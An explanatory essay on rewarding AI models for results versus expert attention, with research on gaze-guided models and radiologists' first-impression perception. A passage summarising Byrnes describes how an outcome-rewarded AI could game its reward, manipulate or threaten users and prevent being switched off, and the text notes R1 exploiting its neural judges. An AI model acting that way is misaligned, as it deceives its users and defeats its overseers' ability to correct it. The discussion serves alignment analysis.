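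Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero learned from human writing. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code written by people. Reinforcement learning probably selected and strengthened ways of reasoning the model had already learned. So the experiment is good evidence that a reward doesn't need to take account of how experts reason, but not that a model can do well without training on their writing.

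But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, Guo and colleagues brought back some examples, using a few thousand solutions in a readable, conversational style. They also added a process reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but they accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

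| Test | R1-Zero | After the examples | After more reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad problems (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in performance after training on the examples to the small number of examples. Comparing the stages does not show how much performance was lost to readability, because the model in the second column also lacked R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning. But readability matters to anyone who has to supervise the model, and a reward based only on an answer key does not encourage it.

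### Proofs that a computer can check

In a recent case from mathematics, many experts expected the wrong answer. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the product has n² entries.

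Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) described "exponent two" as the goal mathematicians were working towards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

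A reward for following the approaches that experts found promising would probably have favoured attempts to reach 2, which is impossible, and might have discouraged the search for this proof. OpenAI had shown in October that 9/4 was achievable, and a co-author of the well-known blog *Computational Complexity* thought it might be the best possible value. But in the blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the same writer admits never having considered that anyone would prove it.

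People could check the result without sharing the experts' expectations or following their approach. OpenAI wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a program tests every step against fixed logical rules. The program accepts a valid step whether or not a mathematician would have thought of it. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

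Experts can study a result like this after the machine has found it. Shpilka (2026) explained the October result within weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and others found their own proofs of it.

People still have to check that the program verified the right statement. Maier describes the file that states the theorem as short and readable. It lists the permitted operations and defines the exponent. It omits division, which the written theorem allows, but this makes little difference to the exponent. A supervisor who cannot follow a 111-page argument can therefore still examine what it establishes. The formal check is worth having. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none written in Lean, because of a sign error.

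The same kind of check can serve as an outcome reward. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Rewarding only results suits proofs unusually well, because a proof contains the grounds for its conclusion, and the checker will reject a shortcut that fails in some cases. A diagnosis does not contain its grounds, so a network that recognises the hospital earns the same reward as one that recognises pneumonia.

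Defenders of outcome rewards could reply that most X-ray models never learned from results, because their labels came from radiologists' reports, which record judgements made before the outcome was known. But better labels alone do not solve the problem, since the Spanish COVID-19 networks learned partly from laboratory tests and still did worse elsewhere.

AlphaGo Zero kept playing new games against an improving opponent, so a habit that worked only by luck was likely to start losing. X-ray models usually lack this check because they learn from a fixed set of films, in which a shortcut can keep working. Self-play still leaves blind spots, and researchers have since beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies designed to exploit them.

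### When the measured result is the wrong goal

An easily measured outcome may not be what anyone wanted. Byrnes (2025) makes this objection to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user asks an AI system to improve their fitness, and the reward is calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes points out that the system could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A capable enough system could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward is a score in a Spanish exam, the system could bribe the examiner.

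Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this problem, and propose that users steer the reward. In simplified form, the reward would be

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a measured signal, such as hours of sleep, and a second learning process adjusts the weights w to keep the user satisfied. Byrnes replies that adjusting the weights does not help if every available combination rewards dangerous behaviour. Satisfaction is also a measurement, and a system could raise it by manipulating or threatening the user. Developers can correct such behaviour today by switching the system off and changing the reward, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once systems are able to anticipate the correction and plan around it.

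Byrnes offers no experiment to support these arguments, which concern future systems that can act widely in the world, unlike an X-ray classifier. A milder form of the problem is real, as the hospital shortcut and DeepSeek's experience with neural judges show. Agreement rewards are also vulnerable to it, since a model can lower a gaze penalty by spreading its attention evenly over the film.

The paint shaker does suggest a reason to look at more than the result, because the tracker records the same number of steps whether the user walks or the machine shakes. Only someone who looks at how the steps were produced can tell the difference. Byrnes notes that another group at DeepMind treats effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger to avoid, while Silver and Sutton treat them as the main benefit of learning from experience. The two sides disagree about whether a person should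 be able to see why an action is good before a machine takes it. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that giving up such strategies would limit what AI can achieve, but thinks nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

### Where results are missing or late

Rewarding only results therefore requires an outcome that someone can measure, that arrives soon enough to learn from, and that is hard to game. DeepSeek had trouble meeting all three requirements when it trained R1. Guo and colleagues had no reliable rule for scoring tasks such as writing, so they used neural networks to judge what people prefer. They used these judges only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them led the model to exploit them. Software engineering tests took so long to run that the team did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and R1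 improved only slightly on the company's earlier model at them.

AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in training, so a 200-move game produced a winner in about 80 seconds, whereas it may take years to learn whether a faint spot on a lung was an early cancer.

Recorded medical outcomes also depend on where experts looked. Doctors biopsy what somebody found suspicious, so if every radiologist overlooks a tumour, nobody biopsies it and the film is recorded as healthy until the patient falls ill. A model rewarded for matching those records would learn to overlook the same tumours, even without being trained on gaze. To avoid this, a hospital would also have to follow up patients whose films looked normal, possibly for years, before using the results as a reward.

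## The case for using expert attention as a weak guide

When results are scarce or late, expert attention could still help a model get started. On this view, the model should treat human attention as a suggestion for where to look first, then use results to decide what to keep. AlphaGo Master learned Go this way, starting from human games and then training to win.

The starting point matters in reinforcement learning because a model can only learn from successes it produces. Suppose the answer to a question depends on one small detail in a crowded picture, and the model looks at that detail in 1% of its attempts. If training compares eight attempts at each question, the model has about an 8% chance of looking at the detail at least once. When all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. If human gaze raises the rate per attempt to 10%,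 the chance rises to 57%. Training can then reinforce the successful attempts, even if the person also looked at many useless places.

Developers can instead keep the human signal throughout training but give it little weight, so that it works mainly as a tie-breaker. In the earlier example of the COVID-19 films, any penalty above zero made the model rely on the cloudy lung rather than the printed letter. Where results clearly favour one option, a small penalty changes little. In the Go example, λ = 0.001 would raise the network's probability for the professional's move only from 0.05 to about 0.051.

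But a weak guide gives way whenever the training results favour something else, and that may be a shortcut as easily as a discovery.

### Gaze first, results afterwards

Sarch and colleagues tested the first version of this idea. They tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. They gave a large model each picture, its question and the list of fixations, but not the correct answer, and had it write solutions whose steps pointed to spots in the picture. They sampled 25 solutions per trial, discarded those with wrong answers or contradictions, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate the rest. The smaller model therefore learned from gaze only through the written solutions, without a gaze term in its loss.

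The conditions differed in how closely the large model had to follow the gaze. In the strictest, it had to explain every fixation. In a looser one, it chose some of the fixations and could not add other locations. In the loosest, which Sarch and colleagues call using gaze as a prior, it could skip fixations and add locations of its own, and it was instructed to rely on the image if it conflicted with the gaze. One control used no gaze. Another required an explanation for every fixation but took the fixations from a different trial. Another condition skipped the rewriting and trained the small model on the raw fixations, interleaved with what the participants had said aloud.

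To measure agreement with human gaze, the researchers put a blurred spot on each place the model mentioned and checked how well the resulting map predicted human fixations on new pictures. A map that does no better than chance scores 0 bits per fixation, and each extra bit means the map gives the fixations twice the probability, on average. Half of the human fixations predict the other half at 1.97 bits.

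| Training solutions | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gaze agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation explained | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Chosen subset | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
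| Gaze as a prior | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |

After fine-tuning, the model that agreed most with human gaze was nearly ten points less accurate than the one that used gaze as a prior. The model with the prior was also more accurate than the one without gaze, but only by 1.1 points. Most of that gain came from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%, while accuracy on charts fell slightly.

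Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for format and nothing for gaze, and the advantage disappeared, with both models reaching 68.8%. This counts against the idea that gaze gives a model a better start, at least if the aim is accuracy. The model may not have needed much help. It could already answer more than half of the questions before any training, and the reinforcement learning drew on about 117,000 questions, compared with 6,411 gaze trials used for fine-tuning. A guide should matter more on tasks where successes are rare, but Sarch and colleagues did not test that.

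Agreement with human gaze rose during reinforcement learning in both models, although the reward did not depend on it. On these tasks, people probably look at the places that contain the answer, so rewarding a model for answers would encourage it to look there too. Some of the rise came from mentioning more places. In the model with the gaze prior, the share of human fixations close to a place the model mentioned rose from 41.9% to 60.2%, while the share of mentioned places close to a human fixation hardly changed.

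The one lasting benefit of the gaze prior was that someone checking the model's work would find its pointers somewhat more reliable. After reinforcement learning, 74.9% of the claims sampled from the solutions of the model trained with the gaze prior were both supported by the picture and attached to the right spot, compared with 70.5% for the model trained without gaze. Another AI model made these judgements, and two people who rated 100 of the same outputs agreed with it 86% and 84% of the time. However, only the model trained without gaze had learned to check its own results much more often.

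### Gaze or format?

Sarch and colleagues conclude that using gaze selectively works better than supervising every fixation. The shuffled control counts against the explanation that human gaze is full of detours that mislead a model. Fixations from the wrong picture produced an accuracy of 55.8%, practically the same as the 55.9% from the right one. If the content of the gaze had caused the damage, replacing it with unrelated content should have changed the accuracy.

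The format is a more likely cause. A solution that must comment on every fixation becomes long and repetitive, and the researchers found that the model trained on such solutions kept revisiting the same places, and its reasoning often became confused or stuck in loops. The large model also used three stages to write the solutions that explained every fixation or a chosen subset, but only one stage to write those that used gaze as a prior or used no gaze. The gap between the chosen subset (62.8%) and the prior (65.3%) could therefore come from the looser use of gaze, the simpler writing procedure, or both.

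A fairer test of the gaze content keeps the prior format and changes only the fixations. Accuracy was 65.3% with real gaze, 64.2% with no gaze and 63.4% with shuffled gaze. Real gaze helped a little and wrong gaze did little harm, as one would expect of a weak guide. Researchers who train text classifiers on highlighted words use a similar control, replacing the highlighted words with random ones. However, the differences are small, and the published margins of error, about 0.2 points, come from repeating the tests, not the training. The prior, subset and every-fixation formats ranked in the same order on two other small models, but that comparison did not include a version without gaze.

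### How much weight to give gaze

Pani and colleagues tested the second version, which keeps the human signal at a low weight throughout training. In GazeAct, the robot's control model learned by imitating 20 human operators. They added the gaze term to the loss and used no reinforcement-learning reward. Across 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task for each version of the model, average success rose from 48.1% without the gaze term to 58.6% with it. Success rose on every task, from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 points for putting a cup on a plate.

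In half of the trials, the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. The gaze term raised success by 10 points in these trials and by 11 in the familiar scenes. If the gaze term worked mainly by stopping the robot from relying on shortcuts in the training scenes, the gain should have been larger when the scenes changed. It seems more likely that gaze helped the robot find small objects and the right places to grip them.

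Their six-task test of the weight λ followed earlier work in simulation. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a paper by two of the same researchers, reports results with gaze predicted by a program instead of recorded from people.

| λ | Success with real robots and recorded gaze | Success in simulation with predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 82.0% |
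| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

In both experiments, only the smallest weight gave a clear benefit. Theory also gives some reason to expect a partial penalty to work best. But neither experiment tried a weight below 0.001, so the best value may be lower, and neither tried one between 0.01 and 10.

Weights for a gaze term do not carry over from one system to another, so developers have to test which weight counts as weak in their own. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) trained programs to play Atari games and drive a simulated car by imitating people, with a gaze term in the loss. After searching for the best settings, they used a weight of λ = 10 for the games and λ = 0.0001 for driving.

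Pani and colleagues also replaced the recorded gaze with other targets, to find out whether any pressure on the model's attention would have helped. These are the average success rates on the same six tasks:

| Target for the model's attention | Success |
|---|---|
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a program | 67.2% |
| No target | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All parts of the image equally | 49.5% |

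Pushing the model's attention towards the centre of the image, or towards everywhere, worked worse than leaving it alone, so the location of the gaze matters. But using a program that predicts where people tend to look, instead of recording operators, gave more than half of the gain. The recorded targets were also partly guesswork, because the operator saw one camera at a time and the team had to work out where the gaze would fall in the other views. When this failed, as it did for 20–30% of the wrist-camera targets they checked, they used the centre of the image.

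Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) got much less from the same kind of loss. In *Gaze Prompts*, they applied it to six two-armed robot tasks, using the weight from the earlier simulation paper. Average success rose from 26.3% to 33.3%, but success fell by at least half on clearing a table (16% to 8%) and folding a towel (42% to 20%). They then drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the operator was looking, and used a small program to predict where to draw it once the robot worked alone. Average success with the crosshair rose to 56.0%.

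A crosshair is more literally a guide than a loss term is, because nothing penalises the model for ignoring it. But the crosshair also gives the model new information at every moment, so the penalty is not the only difference between the two methods. When Zhou and colleagues trained a robot to stack bowls with the crosshair and then removed it, the success rate fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% achieved with the gaze loss.

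Their test with a rolling ball shows what the gaze contributed. The robot caught the ball in 14% of trials with no crosshair, 10% with a crosshair in a random place and 12% with one on the ball itself. A crosshair on the ball's calculated future position raised this to 38%, and one on the predicted human gaze to 52%. The operators looked at the place where they would catch the ball almost a second before they moved, so their gaze contained information about their plan that a label for the ball's position lacks.

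These robot experiments support only part of the original view. The main loss measured how closely the robot copied the operator's movements, and the experiments measured success only in the final test. During training, the robot therefore could not learn from success or failure to depart from human guidance, whereas the model that Sarch and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning could.

### A shortcut added on purpose

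Banayeeanzade and colleagues used video games to run a test that the radiology papers lack. They trained programs with and without gaze data on images to which they had added a known shortcut, a marker showing the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so a program can copy them well by reading the marker, but it then plays badly on its own.

Across 15 games, the gaze term improved scores by an average of 13.0% in the normal versions and 27.1% in the versions with the marker, so gaze helped more when there was a shortcut to avoid. But in 11 of the games, the program trained with gaze and the marker still scored lower than one trained with neither. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes distractions don't affect the expert's gaze, which is not always true.

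### More human attention, equal accuracy

A weak guide might also be worth having if it makes a model easier to understand without making it less accurate. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) makes this case for a vision transformer, an image network that uses attention weights. Knights trained it on 10,000 everyday photographs with maps of human attention, and trained a control copy with the maps shuffled between photographs. The maps came from mouse clicks, which approximate where people look, rather than from eye tracking.

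The network trained on the correct maps matched human attention better than both the original and the control on all five measures. The original favoured large objects over small ones, but the trained network came to favour small ones, as people do. Its accuracy at naming objects stayed level on ordinary, distorted and unfamiliar images.

It is not very surprising that accuracy stayed level, because the training was designed to preserve it. One term in the loss penalised any change in the summary of the image that the network uses to name the object, and Knights froze the part that turns this summary into a name. The answers therefore had little room to change, so the experiment is better evidence that a model's attention can be shifted without harming its decisions than that attending where humans do improves them.

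The same approach failed on a ResNet-50, an older kind of network that has no separate attention weights. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, even though λ was 0.01 rather than the transformer's 1. The ResNet's match with human attention also got worse, so closer agreement with human attention cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

### Whose attention, and on which tasks

Few of the people in these experiments were experts in the way a radiologist is. Sarch and colleagues recruited ordinary participants, and Pani and colleagues recorded robot operators. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with specialists. Eight experts repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays. The researchers blacked out the regions the experts had not viewed, then used the resulting images to train networks to grade severity on a four-level scale. The networks were tested on whole X-rays,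 so the experts' gaze restricted their input only during training.

On 2,897 other films, training with gaze from panels of three, five or eight readers raised the F1 score, averaged over the four grades, by 5.3 to 7.5 points compared with training without gaze. No single reader's gaze produced a statistically significant gain on this measure. Individual readers may skip regions that matter, and others on a panel would cover some of them. Kittisut and colleagues add that the benefit transferred better to some groups of patients than to others.

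The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. People are good at counting objects, reading charts, stacking bowls and putting cups on plates, and the evidence needed for these tasks lies where people look. Experiments on such tasks cannot show whether a weak guide would hold back a model that can detect useful evidence that its teachers miss. Testing this would require a task where useful evidence lies in places people ignore and where the results do not depend on the same people's judgement. AlphaGo Master surpassed its human teachers, but its later training included no term for matching humans, so its success provides little evidence about what happens when a small penalty stays in place throughout training.

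## Do experts look at the cues they use?

A gaze map is a good training target only if experts look at the evidence they use. But an expert may look straight at a tumour and not report it, or may sense that an image is abnormal without looking at any particular spot. Researchers have studied both possibilities since the 1970s, mostly with radiologists, and still disagree about how often experts sense abnormalities in this way.

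### A first glance, then a search

In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too little time to search a film. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, experienced radiologists still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

Kundel and Nodine concluded that radiologists read a film in two stages. The radiologist first takes in the whole image at once and compares it with a learned picture of normal anatomy, then examines the places that don't fit and scans the rest of the film for anything missed at first glance. Kundel and others later tracked radiologists' eye movements over mammograms (breast X-rays) and found that the radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within the first second.

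If this account is right, gaze is a fairly good guide to where the evidence is, because the first impression directs the eyes there. The timing of gaze is less reliable. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review, points out that attention can move faster than the eyes, so the first eye movement may only confirm what the radiologist has already found. A model such as GazeX, which learns the order in which radiologists look, may therefore be learning the order in which they check findings rather than the order in which they notice them.

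Radiologists nearly always look at what they report when it is a small object with a definite position. In an eye-tracking study described in Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists correctly detected lung nodules (small round growths) on CT scans 992 times. In 990 of those cases, their gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule.

### Looking without noticing

However, radiologists in the same study did not report every nodule that came within range of their gaze. One reported only 47 of 100 such nodules, and another reported 103 of 124.

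In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Dennis Carmody used eye tracking to sort the lung nodules that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays into three groups:

| What the eyes did | Kind of error | Share of missed nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Never fixated the nodule | Search | 30% |
| Fixated it briefly | Recognition | 25% |
| Fixated it at length, but the radiologist did not report it | Decision | 45% |

The radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. The distinction between recognition and decision errors is partly a convention. An eye tracker records how long a radiologist looks at a nodule, and researchers infer from a long look that the radiologist considered the nodule and dismissed it.

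Experts can look directly at a large object without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung CT scans. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices with the gorilla, and that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

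The gorilla was irrelevant to the task, and a radiologist searching for small white spots has reason to ignore a large dark shape. The missed nodules are more troubling because the radiologists were looking for them. In both cases, a gaze map would show a bright patch over something the radiologists did not report.

Gaze at findings that experts don't report may still be useful for an agreement reward. If a radiologist stares at a nodule and dismisses it, the nodule shows up in the gaze map even though the report omits it. A model trained to attend there might learn to examine nodules that are missing from the written labels. However, the common methods of cleaning gaze data discard this information. GazeX and CoGaze use only the fixations that accompany something the radiologist says, so they exclude any nodule the radiologist doesn't mention.

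### Half a second with a mammogram

To find out whether experts can use a cue without looking at it, researchers flash an image so briefly that the eyes have little time to move. They need a measure of performance that can't be raised by guessing, since a radiologist who calls every image abnormal will catch every cancer. The usual choice is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and F is the share of normal images that the radiologist calls abnormal. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If H is 69% and F is 31%, the two positions are 0.5 and −0.5, so d′, the difference between them, is 1. If the radiologist says "abnormal" equally often for both kinds of image, d′ is 0. Under the usual assumptions about the bell curves, a d′ of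 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

In *The gist of the abnormal* (2013), the psychologist Karla Evans and four co-workers flashed pairs of mammograms, showing the left and right breasts, at radiologists and at people without medical training. The radiologists reached a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds, while the untrained people did no better than chance. When the radiologists saw mammograms for half a second and then clicked on an empty outline of the breasts where they thought the abnormality was, they found the right place no more often than random clicks would have.

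Evans concluded that the radiologists were responding to something spread across the image, which she and others call the gist. In 2016, Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tried to find out what it was. They tested 49 breast radiologists in four experiments, always with a half-second view:

| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
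|---|---|
| One breast, with an abnormality | 1.16 |
| The opposite breast of a woman with an abnormality | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse shapes only | 0.26 |
| A small patch containing the abnormality | 1.47 |
| A patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 |
| A patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 |

Surprisingly, radiologists could tell the opposite breast from the breasts of healthy women better than chance, even though it contained no visible abnormality. They saw only one side, so they were not comparing the two.

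The cue doesn't seem to be breast density either. Density is the proportion of dense tissue in the breast, and is a known risk factor for cancer. Two other radiologists rated the density of each breast, and their ratings barely correlated with the judgements of abnormality (0.06). But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that someone who judged by density alone would have done about as well on the opposite breasts, and that a larger experiment might find a link.

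Weak signals from separate patches could add up. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches gave independent evidence of equal strength, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, or about 2.8, so a d′ of 0.40 per patch would become 1.13 for a whole breast. The radiologists managed 0.59 on whole opposite breasts, about what two independent patches would give. Either the patches contain largely the same evidence, or half a second is too short to take them all in.

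But a d′ of 0.40 averaged over many patches could mean that nearly every patch carries a faint trace of disease, or that a few patches contain something conspicuous and the rest contain nothing. The cue is diffuse only in the first case.

### Before a cancer is visible

If the cue doesn't depend on a visible tumour, it might appear before the tumour does. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested this with 23 readers and 200 mammograms of single breasts. There were 40 images in each of five groups, and every reader rated each image after half a second. The table gives the median AUC for telling each group from the normal images:

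| Images | Median AUC | Above chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with a visible cancer | 0.813 | 0.313 |
| Opposite breast | 0.648 | 0.148 |
| Two years earlier, with signs that radiologists had missed | 0.642 | 0.142 |
| Two years earlier, with no visible sign | 0.555 | 0.055 |

The result for the opposite breast confirms the earlier finding with different readers and images. The result in the last row is much weaker. A typical reader would rank about 56 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 by chance, but 20 of the 23 readers were above chance, and the best reached 0.674. The result also held after the researchers removed the two highest-scoring images, so it did not depend on one or two outliers.

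Brennan and colleagues also argue that the readers weren't just getting a lucky glimpse of a tumour. If they were, large tumours and those near the centre of the screen should have received higher scores, but the researchers found no such pattern. However, their test could easily have missed a real but modest effect, because it used only the averaged scores of the two best readers, with 40 images per group.

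More viewing time does not clearly strengthen the signal. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) gave 16 radiologists half a second per image and let another 11 look for as long as they liked. The second group, told to go by their first impression and not to search, took about 5.5 seconds on average. On images taken before any cancer was visible, this group did better by d′ but not reliably better by AUC. The groups were small and contained different people, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Untrained people performed at chance even without a time limit, so the skill has to be learned.

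For gaze training, this means that fixation length may be a poor measure of how much a radiologist uses such a cue. The radiologist seems to get most of it at once, and later eye movements reflect a search for something else.

### Did the radiologists know where the cancer was?

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, dispute the claim that radiologists can detect a cancer without knowing where it is. They point out that radiologists whose clicks do no better than chance in a statistical test may still have had a rough idea of the location, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

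They showed 160 single-breast mammograms to 12 experienced readers, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. Half the images contained one mass, a distinct lump. A mass stands out against the dark tissue of fatty breasts, but the pale tissue of dense breasts can hide it. When a reader correctly reported a mass, the researchers checked whether the reader had clicked on it. Random clicks would have landed on the mass 4.4% of the time.

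| Breast tissue and viewing time | d′ | Clicks on the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Fatty, 0.25 seconds | 2.39 | 34.6% |
| Fatty, 1 second | 2.31 | 55.0% |
| Dense, 0.25 seconds | 0.44 | 10.8% |
| Dense, 1 second | 0.82 | 23.8% |

The readers beat chance in every condition. In dense breasts, they located masses better than chance even though they were worse at detecting them than Evans's radiologists.

Carrigan and colleagues offer several explanations for why most clicks still missed the mass. Some clicks fell just outside it, perhaps because readers had to remember its position while answering another question. When the researchers allowed a margin of 27 millimetres, the score for dense breasts at a quarter of a second rose from 10.8% to 20.4%, compared with 9.1% for random clicks. Other clicks clustered on a harmless feature that looked suspicious. On one image, three readers had apparently noticed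 the wrong thing but still received credit for detecting the mass.

The rest could be lucky guesses. Suppose a reader sees the mass in 8 of 20 images and guesses "mass" for a quarter of the other 12. The reader will report 11 masses correctly but will have no idea where 3 of them are. These 3 look like detection without location, although the reader only guessed. Carrigan and colleagues estimated the number of such guesses from how often each reader reported a mass in a normal breast. In dense breasts, guessing could account for all the correct reports with a wrong location. In fatty breasts there seemed to be a few more than guessing would produce, but too few to analyse.

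This is good evidence that radiologists usually have some idea where a distinct mass is, but it doesn't fully settle what happened in Evans's experiments. Those images included architectural distortions, in which tissue is pulled out of shape without forming a lump, leaving no clear edge to click on. The abnormalities were also smaller, averaging 18 millimetres instead of 27. And Evans and colleagues counted clicks on all the abnormal images, including those the radiologist had considered normal, which would make any knowledge of location harder to detect. On the other hand, they report that more confident radiologists did not click more accurately.

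The objections are much weaker against the result for the opposite breast. That breast contained no mass, so inaccurate clicks cannot explain the result. Lucky guesses cannot explain it either, because d′ already accounts for how often the radiologists called healthy women's breasts abnormal. Carrigan and colleagues accept that a global signal is a plausible explanation in this case, but say that it has little bearing on whether radiologists can detect a mass without locating it.

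Their point about suspicious-looking features does apply here, though. The opposite breasts of women with cancer may contain more of these features, each in a definite place, in which case the radiologists would be responding to something local that isn't cancer. Neither group has ruled this out. A direct test would be to have radiologists click on opposite breasts too, and check whether different radiologists chose the same spots.

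### Does the first impression add anything?

A vague impression would hardly matter for training if a careful reading picked up the same information. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 19 radiologists read the same 60 cases, 19 of them cancers, twice. They read them once for half a second and once normally, without being told that the cases were the same.

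A radiologist's first impression had practically no correlation with the same radiologist's careful rating for cancer cases (0.012) and a weak correlation for normal cases (0.238). Multiplying the two scores raised the radiologists' AUC by about 3% on average, though it fell for two of them.

The researchers then did the same with a deep-learning program that scans a mammogram patch by patch for signs of cancer, combining its score with the first impressions of 53 radiologists on 80 new cases. The program alone had an AUC of 0.79, and the averaged first impressions had 0.76. Together they reached 0.88.

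That is a large gain, but there were only 20 cancers, and the margins of error overlap (0.63–0.89 for the program, 0.79–0.94 for the combination). No clinic could have 53 radiologists glance at every mammogram, and the average gain from adding one radiologist's impressions was about 3%. For 19 of the 53, adding their impressions did not help the program.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from a special kind of cue. Any second opinion helps if its errors differ from those of the first, and Gandomkar and colleagues did not test whether a second careful reading would have helped the radiologists as much as a half-second glance did. A correlation near zero is also easy to get when one score is noisy and the other has only five levels. The glances clearly contained some information about cancer that the program had not extracted, but this doesn't prove that the information was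 spread over the whole breast.

Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) provide more direct support in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, where they tried to predict the first impressions from the images. They collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in earlier experiments of this kind. For each image, they computed 130 statistics, some describing the spread of brightness over the breast and others how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. A program then used these statistics to separate the quarter of images with the highest average ratings from the quarter with the lowest.

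It did this with an AUC of 0.79 over all the images. The AUC was 0.82 for normal breasts, 0.83 for breasts that later developed cancer but showed no visible sign of it, and 0.69 for breasts with a current cancer. The lower figure for current cancers is what one would expect if a visible tumour also affects the rating.

Several of the most useful statistics don't depend on where things are in the image. They include the range of brightness and skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of brightness is. Both would stay the same if someone shuffled the pixels of the breast image. So a program can predict a good deal of what radiologists feel at first glance without any information about location.

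The figures probably overstate how well the method works, since Siviengphanom and colleagues left out the middle half of the images, where the ratings were hardest to tell apart. The program was also predicting the readers' impressions, which are sometimes wrong, and the statistics that predict an impression may not be the ones that cause it. Dense tissue also changes the distribution of brightness, so density may explain part of the result.

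### A cue with no place to reward

If the signal in the opposite breast is diffuse, a gaze map from the half-second experiment would be almost useless as a target. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen, and the radiologist had time for perhaps two deliberate fixations, so the map would show a bright spot near the centre whatever the breast was like. A map from an ordinary reading would be fuller, but it would record a search for tumours and look much like the map of any other careful search.

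Training a model to match the map could also make it worse at using the cue. Take the simplest case, in which each patch provides independent evidence with the same d′, called δ, and the model adds up the evidence using its attention weights sⱼ. Its overall d′ is

δ / √(Σⱼ sⱼ²)

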